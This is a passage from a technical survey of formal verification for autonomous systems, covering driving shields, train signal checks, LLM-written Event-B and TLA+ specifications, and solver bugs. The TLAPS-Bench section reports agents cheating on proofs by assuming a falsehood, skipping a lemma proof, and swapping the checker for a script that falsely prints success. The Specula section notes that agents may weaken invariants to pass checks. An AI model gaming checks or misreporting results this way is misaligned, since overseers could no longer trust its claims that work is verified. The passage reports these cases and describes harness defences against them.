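        VehiclesY(v) > -3.5 ∧ VehiclesY(v) < 3.5)
  THEN
    Crash :∈ BOOL ||
    VehiclesX :∈ Vehicles → ℝ || ...
  END
```

EgoVehicle is the car the agent drives. The limit is 45 instead of 40 because the model measures distance between vehicle centres, and each vehicle is 5 metres long.

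The symbol :∈ means that the variable may take any value from the set, so after FASTER the other vehicles can be anywhere and Crash can be true or false. Adding the invariant Crash = FALSE would make the obligation Inv ∧ Op ⇒ Inv′ fail. The model determines which actions the car may take, but it contains no physics that could be used to prove that those actions avoid a collision. Vu describes such a proof as future work and measures the shield's effect instead.

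### Some action is always allowed

A shield that forbade all five actions would leave the agent with nothing to do. To show that this can't happen, let L and R mean that the shield allows LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT, and let c mean that the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away. The guard of SLOWER is then ¬(c ∧ (L ∨ R)), and the claim is

L ∨ R ∨ ¬(c ∧ (L ∨ R))

If L or R is true, the shield allows a lane change. If both are false, then c ∧ (L ∨ R) is false, so the shield allows SLOWER. The claim therefore holds in every state.

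An allowed action can still be a bad one. If vehicles are close by on all sides, only SLOWER is allowed, even when it is too late to brake. The guards in the table also don't mention the edge of the road. No vehicle can be further left than the leftmost lane, so the guards, taken literally, allow LANE_LEFT there and forbid SLOWER if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. The only allowed actions would then be lane changes, one of them off the road. An engineer who reuses these rules should make sure that the full model excludes this case.

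### One thousand runs

Vu tested two agents that had been trained without a shield. During training, the first lost 1 point for a collision and earned up to 0.5 for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. It drove recklessly, so the second agent lost 2 points for a collision and earned 0.2 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Each agent then drove 1,000 runs without the shield and 1,000 with it. A run lasted 60 seconds or until a collision.

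With n runs and a share p of them free of collisions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the first agent with the shield, p = 0.918 and n = 1,000, so the margin is 1.7 percentage points.

| Agent | Shield | Runs without a collision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 45.4% | 42.3–48.5% |
| First | Yes | 91.8% | 90.1–93.5% |
| Second (higher penalty) | No | 78.5% | 76.0–81.0% |
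| Second (higher penalty) | Yes | 97.4% | 96.4–98.4% |

The improvements are far too large to be due to chance. The shield also helped the first agent more than better training helped the second. It reduced the first agent's average speed only from 23.4 to 21.5 metres per second, and the agent covered 1,213 metres per run instead of 876 because fewer runs ended early.

Both agents still drive very badly. In 1,000 shielded runs covering about 1,213 kilometres, the first agent had 82 collisions, or about one every 15 kilometres. The second had about one every 48 kilometres. The intervals account only for random variation within this simulator, not for traffic that behaves differently.

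Replaying the second agent's remaining crashes in ProB showed why almost all of them happened. The car came up behind a slower vehicle and chose SLOWER, in line with the shield, but the action had no effect because the simulator did not let the agent set a target speed below 20 metres per second. Lowering the minimum to 19 wasn't a good remedy, because the car then sometimes fell behind all the other traffic, where it avoided collisions without showing that the agent could drive. In one run, the car and another vehicle moved into the middle lane from opposite sides at the same moment.

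Replay is useful for repairing a shield too. In one crash recorded without the shield, the agent moved left at high speed and hit the vehicle in front. When Vu replayed the run with the shield on, ProB blocked the LANE_LEFT step, so the shield would have prevented the crash. After changing a guard, a modeller can replay the old crashes in this way, then rerun the simulation to check that the change has not caused new ones.

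### A distance that depends on speed

A fixed limit of 40 metres is too long in slow traffic and too short in fast traffic. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, computes the distance instead. It assumes that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind first accelerates for its whole reaction time and only then brakes:

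d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear vehicle's maximum acceleration, b_min is the braking the rear vehicle can rely on, and b_max is the front vehicle's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required distance is 0. The first two terms are the distance covered while reacting, the third is the rear vehicle's braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance.

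If both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is one second, and all three limits on acceleration and braking are 5 m/s², then d = 20 + 2.5 + 62.5 − 40 = 45 metres, slightly more than the fixed rule requires for FASTER. If the rear car travels at 30 m/s and the front car still travels at 20 m/s, then d = 30 + 2.5 + 122.5 − 40 = 115 metres, but the fixed rule would let the rear car accelerate with only about a third of that distance between them.

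Leuschel wrote a second B model whose guards use this formula. Vu also retrained the agents and let them choose any target speed from 0 to 40 metres per second in steps of 5, which removed the problem with the minimum speed. A third, adversarial agent earned rewards for speed, lane changes and collisions. The table gives the share of collision-free runs, again out of 1,000:

| Agent | No shield | Fixed distances | Computed distances |
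|---|---|---|---|
| First, retrained | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Second, retrained | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

Without any shield, the first agent went from 45.4% to 93.0%, so the new speed range and rewards did about as much as the original shield had. For the two ordinary agents, the two shields differ by one run in 1,000, which is too little to show which is better. The shields differ more with the adversarial agent. It looks for ways to crash, so almost all the safety in its last column comes from the shield.

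Most of its 13 remaining crashes happened at top speed, apparently because the car's braking distance exceeded its sensors' range. (The thesis states the reverse, which would not explain a crash.) A distance rule does not help if the sensors detect the vehicle ahead too late.

A result of 100% also needs an interval, but the formula above wrongly gives a margin of zero. When none of n runs fails, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 3/n, here 0.3%. The 1,000 runs total less than 17 hours, so they are compatible with a collision every five and a half hours of driving.

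### When the backup must take over

Some designs keep a second controller in reserve instead of filtering the network's choices. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, drives the car most of the time. A decision module switches between it and a simple baseline controller that can bring the car to safety. It is hard to design the module so that it switches to the baseline controller early enough to keep the car safe.

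Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, derived the switching rule for a car that has to pull over and stop at a given point on the shoulder. In the last stage, the car is already in the shoulder lane. It can still stop in time if

x_target − x ≥ v² / 2b

where b is comfortable braking. This is the invariant. The baseline controller preserves it by cruising for a computed time and then braking. The advanced controller might do anything, so the decision module has to assume the worst, which is full acceleration.

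The module's choice takes effect only in the next cycle, so it must look two cycles ahead. Suppose a cycle lasts one second, b and the maximum acceleration are both 2 m/s², and the car is travelling at 10 m/s with 71 metres to go. After two seconds of full acceleration, it would have covered 24 metres and reached 14 m/s. It would then have 47 metres left and need 49 to stop, so the module hands over now.

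In the worst case, the advanced controller covers 11 metres and reaches 12 metres per second during the current cycle. That leaves 60 metres, and braking takes 36. The baseline controller cruises for two seconds, brakes for six, and stops exactly at the target. If the module had checked only one cycle ahead, it would have left the advanced controller in charge for another second because 60 metres is more than 36, and by then it would have been too late to stop in time.

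Kobayashi and colleagues found this condition when they could not prove without it that the advanced controller preserves the invariant. They built the model in three refinement steps, first for the controller as a whole, then for its three parts, and finally for the baseline controller's manoeuvres. The same structure worked for the previous stage, in which the car changes to the shoulder lane behind another vehicle. Rodin generated the proof obligations, but its automatic provers work poorly with the extension for real numbers, so they proved every obligation by hand.

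Their result covers any network, which no number of test runs could do, but it assumes that the advanced controller stays within the speed limit, the sensors make no errors, and a lane change takes a fixed, known time. An engineer could allow for small sensor errors with a safety margin. The result also assumes that the other vehicles drive at constant speed, even though the distance they must leave allows for emergency braking, and this assumption is the hardest to accept on a real road.

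### A proof for continuous motion

An Event-B model of this kind checks the car once per cycle, so it could miss a collision between two checks. The theorem prover KeYmaera X verifies hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and objects move continuously in between. Its users describe the motion with differential equations, such as x′ = v and v′ = a, where the prime means the rate of change, not the next state.

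The highway experiments led Vu's group to propose safe highway driving as the case study for the 2025 ABZ conference. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, verified a version with one lane and two cars. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The controlled car reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and its braking power may vary between a minimum and a maximum. They proved that if the cars start far enough apart, they never collide, however long the trip lasts. KeYmaera X checks the proof for following another car in about 15 seconds, but people first had to find the invariant.

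Under that invariant, the car can still stop behind the car ahead if it brakes with its weakest guaranteed force and the car ahead brakes with its strongest. Before accelerating, the car must also leave room for the distance it covers until its next decision. This condition requires the same distance as responsibility-sensitive safety, plus the length of a car. The rule that Vu tested on three lanes is therefore proved for one lane, but only the test results support it for lane changes.

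Prebet and colleagues then used the proof to derive a formula that a program can evaluate for each decision. The formula takes the positions and speeds of the two cars and the action that the network ranks highest, and it is true only if the proof covers that action. They used it in a monitor, which replaces an unsafe action with braking, and in a shield, which selects the safe action that the network ranks highest. They tested both in 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard, each starting from a state where a crash was still avoidable. The network crashed in 99.6% of the runs on its own and in none with the monitor or the shield.

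The tool NCubeV can use the same formula to check the network itself, by searching its whole input range for states in which it outputs an unsafe action. This is possible only for small networks, since the computation required grows exponentially with network size. For the first network, the search took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of such states. Sampling from these regions in the simulator produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 with a braking car ahead. The network had not been trained to allow for emergency braking because the simulator's other drivers hardly ever do it.

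Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network in traffic where cars ahead often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions in which it chose unsafe actions. Starting the simulator from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with braking ahead. The 1,000 runs were a fair sample of the simulator's random starting states, but those rarely or never included the dangerous states, which a driver could still end up in.

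The comparison also exposed mistakes in the simulator. In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have crashed even with emergency braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator moves cars in small jumps. With smaller jumps, emergency braking would have prevented these crashes, although the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all cases. A more serious discrepancy was in the meaning of "brake". Braking always slows the car in the written case study, but in the simulator's original setting it lowers a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues had to change the setting and train new networks before their proof applied to the simulation.

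### A train that reads signals

In the highway experiments, the simulator gave the shield exact positions, but a train that finds signals with a camera can get them wrong. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) built a demonstrator that connects a B model of a train in a shunting yard to a real image-recognition network. The group had previously verified the steering part of the model on the assumption that the train sees every signal correctly, and the demonstrator showed what happens when it does not.

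At each step, the program picks a video image that matches the train's position and the state of the signals in the model, and the network looks for a signal in it. Two safeguards can check the result:

- The shield has a map of the signals. It ignores any signal that the network reports elsewhere, and it stops the train if the network reports none where one should be.
- The certificate checker receives the part of the image in which the network found a signal and looks for expected features, such as contours, with conventional image processing. If it can't find them, it rejects the detection.

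The checker is small and predictable, so engineers can certify it by established methods, which they can't do for the network. Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination. A run counted as safe if no situation arose in which an accident could have happened.

| Shield | Certificate checker | Safe runs | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100% | 6.4 |
| Off | On, except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 |
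| Off | On | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| On | Off | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| On | On, except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| On | On | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect score in the first two rows doesn't show that the train responds safely to real signals, because it never reached one. The network repeatedly detected stop signals that weren't there, and the train halted at the first of these. A safety evaluation therefore also needs to measure progress.

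The last row was the surprise, because adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. The 95% intervals, about 79 to 86% without the checker and 59 to 67% with it, are far apart. The checker did remove every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones, including stop signals. Replaying the runs in ProB revealed how this led to danger:

1. The network correctly sees a signal that permits the train to proceed. The shield expected a signal here, so it is satisfied.
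2. The signal changes to stop.
3. The network sees the stop signal, but the checker rejects the detection.
4. The train drives past the signal.

The checker makes a train safer when it rejects a false "proceed", but it can cause an accident if it rejects a true "stop". Exempting stop signals from the check brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the share without a checker. The remaining runs were still unsafe because the network itself sometimes misses a signal. A shield that required a new detection before every movement might catch more of these cases but cause more unnecessary stops.

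Gruteser and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, and the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for a real railway. The images were picked at random from a collection, not taken in sequence from a continuous ride, and a real yard may not match its map.

### Rovers, satellites and agent plans

The gap between simulation and hardware also appears in space robotics. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements in FRET, including some on choosing the grasping point and on the force applied. They proved some properties with Dafny and checked others with runtime monitors, which detected faults that the engineers had planted. On the physical test rig, however, the hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

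Some autonomous systems choose among plans that programmers wrote as explicit rules, instead of making decisions with a neural network. These systems can be specified directly. Farrell and colleagues report that researchers have model checked a robot butler's rules in this way. Explicit rules are easier to verify, but learned components usually scale better to complicated surroundings.

The 2026 programme of ABZ includes work on both kinds of problem. One talk covers a planetary rover in abnormal situations, modelled in the specification language Quint, and another covers the security of autonomous satellite docking. A third presents an Event-B encoding of the syntax of a language for agent plans, including the syntax for goals and recovery from failures. That project's next step is to model how the language runs, which is also needed to prove what an agent does when it follows a plan.

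### A checklist for learned components

A safety report on a system with learned components should list separately what its authors proved, what they measured and what they assumed. Some conditions no longer have to be assumed if a monitor tests them while the system runs, for instance by checking that the car ahead never brakes harder than the model allows.

| Status | Question |
|---|---|
| Proved | Which property holds, for which model and under which hypotheses? |
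| Proved | May the network choose any permitted action, or does the proof rely on it behaving well? |
| Proved | Is at least one action always allowed? |
| Proved | Does the property hold at every moment or only once per cycle? |
| Measured | How many runs were there, how many failed, and what is the confidence interval? |
| Measured | Who chose the starting states, and how did the other vehicles behave? |
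| Measured | What happened with an agent that tries to cause accidents? |
| Measured | How far did the vehicle get? |
| Assumed | What can the sensors miss or report wrongly, and what does the system do then? |
| Assumed | How strong are the brakes, how long is the reaction time, and what may others do? |
| Assumed | Does each action have the same effect in the model, the simulator and the vehicle? |

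## Using language models to write specifications

A language model can draft a specification from requirements in ordinary English. Vu's validation obligations and FRET exposed many misunderstandings in this step from English to specification. A model writes a page of Event-B or TLA+ in seconds, so most of the remaining work is checking it.

### Draft, check, repair, review

A typical process looks like this:

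1. A person gives the model the requirements, often with a few examples of the specification language.
2. The model drafts the variables, invariants and operations.
3. A parser and a type checker examine the draft. If they report errors, the model receives the messages and corrects the text.
4. A solver or model checker tests the invariants. If it finds a counterexample or leaves an obligation unproved, the model receives that result and tries again.
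5. When no check fails, a person compares the specification with the requirements.

Suppose the requirements for the birthday book include this sentence: "Adding a name that is already in the book changes nothing." The model's first draft of the operation is

known′ = known ∪ {n} ∧ birthday′ = birthday ∪ {(n, d)}

The parser accepts it, but the solver returns a counterexample in which Alice has two dates. The model repairs the draft by replacing one symbol:

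known′ = known ∪ {n} ∧ birthday′ = birthday ⊕ {(n, d)}

Now every check passes. Nobody has two dates, the domain of birthday still equals known, and the operation can happen and can change the state. But entering Alice again replaces her date, which the requirement forbids. The counterexample showed that having two dates was wrong, but not which one to keep.

A theorem taken directly from the requirement would have exposed the mistake:

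n ∈ known ⇒ birthday′ = birthday

It helps if a person writes such theorems before the model starts, because a model that misreads a sentence may make the same mistake in both the operation and the theorem. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of research in this area, describes similar advice from one study, which is that developers should first list the properties themselves and then ask the model for any they have missed.

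### Event-B Agent

*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to automate the first four steps for Event-B. The model first plans the refinement, assigning requirements to each version of the specification. It then drafts each version in a fixed format that prevents most syntax errors. ProB searches for counterexamples within a bound, and Rodin's provers try to prove the obligations.

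If an obligation remains unproved, the tool compares the state of the proof with seven common situations and suggests repairs, such as strengthening a guard. GPT-5 chooses an edit from a fixed list and fills in the details. After every change to the specification, the tool replays all the proofs so that it doesn't miss a new mistake by relying on an outdated proof.

Wang and colleagues tried this on 27 systems, including textbook examples by Abrial. To measure the effect of the suggested repairs, they also ran a version without them. The table shows the share of refinement obligations that each version proved:

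| Systems | Requirements per system | Without repair guidance | With repair guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3–8 | 77.8% | 100% |
| Medium | 9–13 | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| Complex | 14–24 | 46.5% | 82.1% |
| Average | | 67.7% | 92.6% |

Both versions received the provers' results, so the table shows how much the guidance helped. The feedback itself could have helped more. The full tool took 74 minutes per system on average and used about 1.7 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

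Wang and colleagues also report that the final specifications fulfilled 93.8% of the requirements. This figure is less certain because it depends on properties proved for an early version still holding in later ones, and 18% of the proof obligations that would guarantee this were left unproved for the complex systems. GPT-5 also labelled which part of the specification covered which requirement. People corrected labels in the wrong format, but the score doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a formula means the same as the written requirement.

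One of the published repairs shows why that matters. The task is to find a position j at which a function f has its smallest value. At the end, j must be in the domain of f, and f(j) must be the minimum. GPT-5 first wrote the invariant

has_j = TRUE ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))

Rodin could not prove that f(j) always has a value, because j might lie outside the domain. The tool then applied an edit named "strengthen invariant":

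has_j = TRUE ∧ j ∈ dom(f) ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))

The obligation now succeeds, but the extra condition makes the invariant weaker. If j is outside the domain, the left-hand side is false and the invariant holds automatically. The requirement needs the condition on the other side:

has_j = TRUE ⇒ j ∈ dom(f) ∧ f(j) = min(ran(f))

The weaker invariant did no harm in this case, because the event that ends the search sets j correctly. But it would not detect a faulty event that chose a position outside the domain.

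For the same task, an adapted version of another tool, PAT-Agent, produced a specification in which the search could finish only if the smallest value was 3. Model checking found nothing wrong with it.

### TLA+ without a second attempt

Studies of TLA+ report much lower success rates. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) collected 205 specifications and tested 30 models on 26 of them, using most of the others as worked examples or for tuning. The models received comments from the original files and could not correct their answers.

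Averaged over 25 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), at best 26.6% of runs passed the parser and 8.6% passed TLC. These two figures come from different styles of prompt. With the other three styles, no run passed TLC, mostly because of problems in the test set-up such as missing modules, so those zeros are weak evidence about the models.

Results also varied widely between models. A small version of DeepSeek R1 passed TLC on 14 of the 26 specifications, while many models passed it on none. GPT-5, which Bisharat and colleagues tested separately with one prompt style, wrote valid TLA+ for all 26 and passed TLC on seven. Typical syntax errors included semicolons, which belong in C or Java, and mathematical symbols such as ∈ where the parser requires plain text.

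*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test by the same group, gave six models one attempt at each of 100 specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 87% of its answers passing the parser and 16% passing TLC. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed TLC on 10% and GPT-5 on 4%.

Most of these failures came from mismatched names. TLC reads a configuration file that lists constants and properties by name, and the models did not receive this file. If a model called an invariant TypeInvariant and the file listed TypeOK, the answer failed even if it was otherwise correct. When the models received the names, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 26%.

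A pass could also mean little. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had 30 passes between them. In nine of these, the system never left its initial state, and in nine others TLC checked only that the variables had the right types. TLC tested some real behaviour in the remaining 12.

*TLA+-Bench* also gives a stricter count of five, but the test behind it is flawed. The test replaces the checked invariant with TRUE and counts the original pass as meaningful only if TLC then fails. TRUE holds in every state, so TLC can fail only for another reason, such as the specification also using the invariant's definition to describe its initial states. A better test would introduce an error into an operation and check whether TLC reports a violation of the invariant.

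In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) compared specifications by their behaviour, so differences in variable names did not matter. Every run of the language model's specification had to be a run of a human-written reference specification, and vice versa. The comparison also used the reference's own invariants, whereas under the older method an answer that defined TypeOK as TRUE could pass.

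Claude Opus 4.8 scored 28.3% on 111 tasks when names had to match, and 38.4% on the 90 tasks that allowed a comparison of behaviour. When names had to match, it scored 68.5% on the 33 tasks whose descriptions stated every required name, although those tasks may also have been easier in other ways.

### Alloy formulas

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*, set a smaller task. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 for 20 different formulas for each of 11 textbook properties, such as "every element in S is related to itself". The Alloy Analyzer then searched for any difference between each answer and a reference formula, with at most three objects. Added up over the 11 properties, the results were:

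| Model | Correct | Syntax error | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 107 of 220 | 57 | 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 158 of 220 | 35 | 27 |

For the property just quoted, 18 of o3-mini's 20 formulas were valid Alloy but had the wrong meaning. The Analyzer detected these errors only because it had a reference formula to compare them with. A real project that needs a model to draft the formula has no such reference.

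Writing 20 versions is harder than writing one, but these properties probably appear many times in the models' training data. The study also contains a little evidence about feedback. Each of the two models had to complete 11 partly written formulas and made one syntax error, which it corrected on the second attempt after the error was reported.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Model | Task | Feedback from tools | Result |
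|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 27 Event-B systems | Repeated | 92.6% of refinement obligations proved |
| *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* | 25 open-weight models | 26 TLA+ specifications | None | 8.6% of runs pass TLC |
| The same | GPT-5 | The same 26 | None | 27% pass TLC |
| *TLA+-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 TLA+ specifications | None | 16% pass TLC, or 26% with names given |
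| *ALIAS* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 TLA+ specifications | None | 38.4% behave like the reference |
| Hong and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 | 11 Alloy properties | None | 49% and 72% of formulas correct |

GPT-5 appears in both the best and the worst results, so the age of the model can't be the main reason they differ. The Event-B figure counts individual proof obligations after repeated repair. The TLA+ figures count whole specifications written in a single attempt, and one wrong name makes a specification fail.

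Event-B Agent proved 97.9% of all obligations, which is a weaker result than fully proving 97.9% of systems. Its specifications had 182 obligations on average. If each obligation succeeded independently with that probability, the chance that a specification of average size had none left open would be 0.979¹⁸², or about 2%. The real share is probably much higher, because failures tend to cluster in the same specifications.

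Newer models seem to write better specifications, but the comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 exaggerates the progress. *TLA+-Bench* removed trivial specifications with only one reachable state, while *ALIAS* must have kept at least 11 of them. GPT-5's score also rose, from 4% to 9%, so part of the increase probably comes from easier tasks.

### Models of late 2026

The available results for newer models concern proofs about existing specifications. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 70 difficult properties of real systems and protocols, and lets them use TLC, Apalache and TLAPS. Given three attempts at each property, GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. *TLA-Verus* (2026) translates TLA+ specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40 of its proof tasks, but no proof guarantees that the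 translations match the original specifications.

A model that proves difficult theorems will probably also be better at repairing drafts, but these tests don't measure whether it understands requirements. While preparing *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications. In one case, an agent found that MongoDB's specification let a single transaction read data from two points in time. Earlier model checking had missed this error, which requires two routers, because it used only one.

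Some agents also tried to cheat:

- One added the assumption that a false statement was true, from which anything follows.
- One relied on a lemma and left out its proof.
- One replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved."

The test harness rejects all three. It keeps the specification and the theorems read-only, traces every lemma back to a proof, and repeats the final check on a clean copy of the tools. When the model writes the specification, a project can't make all of it read-only, but it can protect the theorems that people have derived from the requirements.

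### ValidAItion, where people have the last word

CLEARSY's ValidAItion project uses a language model for the railway data rules described earlier. Lecomte and Germain report that Claude helped extract the 147 rules from the ETCS standards and drafted 82 rules in the mathematical language of B. Of the 82, 22 come from the standards, and the other 60 are engineering conventions and consistency checks, such as the rule that no two platforms overlap.

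The 82 drafts cover fewer than 82 of the 147 rules. The track data is sufficient for 43 of the rules, and 21 of those still need a draft. The other 104 concern the content of the messages (45), the equipment on the train (30), operating procedures (19) and encoding (10).

Claude can read the simulator's database and propose changes through a restricted interface. CLEARSY's Data Solver checks the rules, and the simulator has to load any scenario Claude writes. Engineers then review eight kinds of material, including how well each rule matches its clause in the standard and the counterexamples the solver returns. CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review every rule, and it now applies this requirement to Claude's drafts. The review is also meant to support a later argument for tool qualification.

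The solver and the reviewers caught several kinds of mistake. Some drafts mixed up a position measured from the start of one edge with a position along the whole line. Both are distances in metres, so a rule that mixes them can still be valid B. Other drafts applied the minimum distance between balises too broadly.

Lecomte and Germain's main example of a rejected draft is less persuasive. Claude wrote a scenario with correct syntax, and the simulator rejected it because two checksums were missing. This shows that the barrier works for a defective file, but it is little evidence that the barrier would stop a rule with the wrong meaning.

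The project has not yet measured several things that a reader would want to know:

- how many drafts the reviewers accepted, rejected or sent back
- how long the review of a rule takes, compared with writing it by hand
- how all 82 rules perform on the three realistic databases (so far CLEARSY has run three rules on one of them)
- whether a scenario serves its intended purpose, which compliance with the standards doesn't show

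### Specula, where agents do everything

Lecomte and Germain want the formal rules to remain authoritative and the model only to assist. By contrast, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, consider human review of generated specifications expensive and unreliable, and have built a system that works without it.

Specula uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 by default, to write a TLA+ specification of existing software. The model reads the code, documentation and bug reports to infer invariants, and must cite evidence for each one. Specula then compares the specification with the program by trace validation, as CCF's developers did. When TLC finds a counterexample, Specula tries to reproduce it in the program.

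Cheng and colleagues know that an agent may weaken an invariant or adjust the specification to make a check pass. The two checks are supposed to prevent this. One fails if the specification is too strict to allow the recorded runs, and the other fails if it is loose enough to reach states that violate the invariants. But if the agent weakens the invariant itself, both checks can still pass.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced all of them in the code. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by July 2026. This is strong evidence that agents can write useful specifications without help. Because a test reproduces each bug, a mistake in the specification can waste computing time but can't easily cause a false alarm.

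The number of bugs that Specula missed is harder to determine. If it infers an invariant from faulty code, it may treat the fault as intended behaviour. In MongoDB, for example, it found that the usual rule about committed data didn't apply, because the database can report an entry as committed while a majority of servers hold it only in memory. The revision history showed that this was deliberate, so Specula adopted a weaker rule. In a system with a less detailed revision history, Specula could weaken a rule in the same way and miss a bug.

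One possible safeguard is to have the model write specifications from separate sources. In *LM2Alloy* (2026), GPT-4o writes one Alloy specification from a library's documentation and another from its source code, then tests the library against each. If a test fails only for the specification written from the documentation, the code may not match its documentation.

### Evidence that would decide between them

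The two projects have different aims, which explains part of the disagreement. Specula looks for bugs, and a reproduced bug is useful even if the specification has gaps. ValidAItion has to show that data does not violate certain rules, so a rule with the wrong meaning could let an error through.

For specifications used as evidence of safety, the most informative number would be how many drafts reviewers reject after the solver has accepted them. Reviewers add little if they reject almost none over several hundred requirements, but if they reject one in ten, agents working alone would have delivered those mistakes. CLEARSY plans to publish counts of accepted and rejected drafts, which would provide this number if they separate the solver's rejections from the reviewers'.

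Reviewers also miss errors, as the two people who compared the speeds at La Milesse did. A fair trial would therefore give engineers and agents the same drafts, some with planted misreadings such as the ⊕ in the birthday book. If independent checks of 300 requirements found no remaining misreadings, the 95% upper limit for the error rate would be about 1%, by the 3/n rule used for the highway runs.

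Researchers could test Specula on old versions of programs containing bugs that developers fixed only after the model's training had ended. Comparing the share of these bugs it finds with and without a person reviewing the invariants would show how much the review helps. Both trials should use current models and record the hours people spend, since whether a month of review is worthwhile for catching two more errors depends on what the system controls.

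## Checking the solvers themselves

In 2009 engineers at Siemens began using ProB instead of custom proof procedures to check railway data. Bendisposto, Krings and Leuschel (2014), in *Who watches the watchers*, explain that after this change ProB's developers could no longer rely on the B provers to catch an error that ProB missed, so they had to test ProB itself much more strictly.

A verdict is right only if every part of the tool that produced it works. The table gives one fault for each part. The faults come from that paper and from *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), except those in the array procedure and the build tool, which earlier sections described.

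| Part | A fault that someone found |
|---|---|
| Parser | ProB read FIN, the B operator for all finite subsets, as FIN1, which leaves out the empty set |
| Translation | Sundance, an SMT solver, ignored commands that withdraw an assumption |
| Algorithm | {log}'s published array procedure misses the array [1, 1] |
| Implementation | Z3 miscounts the elements of some sets |
| Underlying engine | The Prolog system under ProB sometimes returned {} instead of {{}}, the set that contains the empty set |
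| Output | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

### Which wrong answers are dangerous

| Use of the solver | Dangerous error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Proving an invariant | A wrong "unsatisfiable" | A false property counts as proved |
| Searching within a scope, exploring states or checking data | A missed counterexample | A faulty design or dataset looks correct |
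| Checking that an operation can occur | A wrong "satisfiable" | A vacuous specification passes |
| Generating tests | A wrong "unsatisfiable" | The tester never gets a test that should exist |
| Evaluating a shield's guards | A guard that wrongly counts as true | The system may take a forbidden action |

A spurious counterexample mostly wastes time, but it does harm if the author believes it and weakens a correct invariant. A wrong "unsatisfiable" result is harder to notice because it comes with no values to inspect.

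Philipp found such an error in Z3's theory of finite sets:

B ⊆ {0, 1, 2, 3} ∧ 0 ∈ B ∧ |B ∪ B| = 4

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies this formula, but Z3 returned "unsat" with its default settings in every version Philipp tried, including one with recent repairs to the same theory. Philipp reported three defects to Z3's maintainers on 18 November 2026, and they closed all three reports within three days, two with a fix.

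A tool that calls Z3 is at risk from this error only if it uses the finite-set theory, and it may encode sets in another way. The formula is short enough to try on any set solver. In {log} it is

```
subset(B,{0,1,2,3}) & 0 in B & un(B,B,C) & size(C,4)
```

and the right answer is a solution, not "no".

### Proofs about the algorithm

Cristiá and colleagues cite published proofs that {log}'s decision procedures are sound, complete and terminating. The rules as written therefore always lead to the right answer for the stated classes of formulas.

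The proofs cover those rules but not the SWI-Prolog code that implements them in {log}. A programmer can forget a case that the rule on paper includes. The extensions for state machines, which generate the proof obligations and the tests, add more than 3,000 lines of code. If the generator dropped the second branch of addBirthday, {log} could correctly prove an obligation that covers only half of the operation. The proofs also don't cover the combinations of operators for which {log} is known to be unsound.

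Proving ProB's own code correct would not check the Prolog system it runs on. Bendisposto and colleagues found two bugs in SICStus Prolog, including the one that lost the empty set. They note that such a proof would not have revealed either bug.

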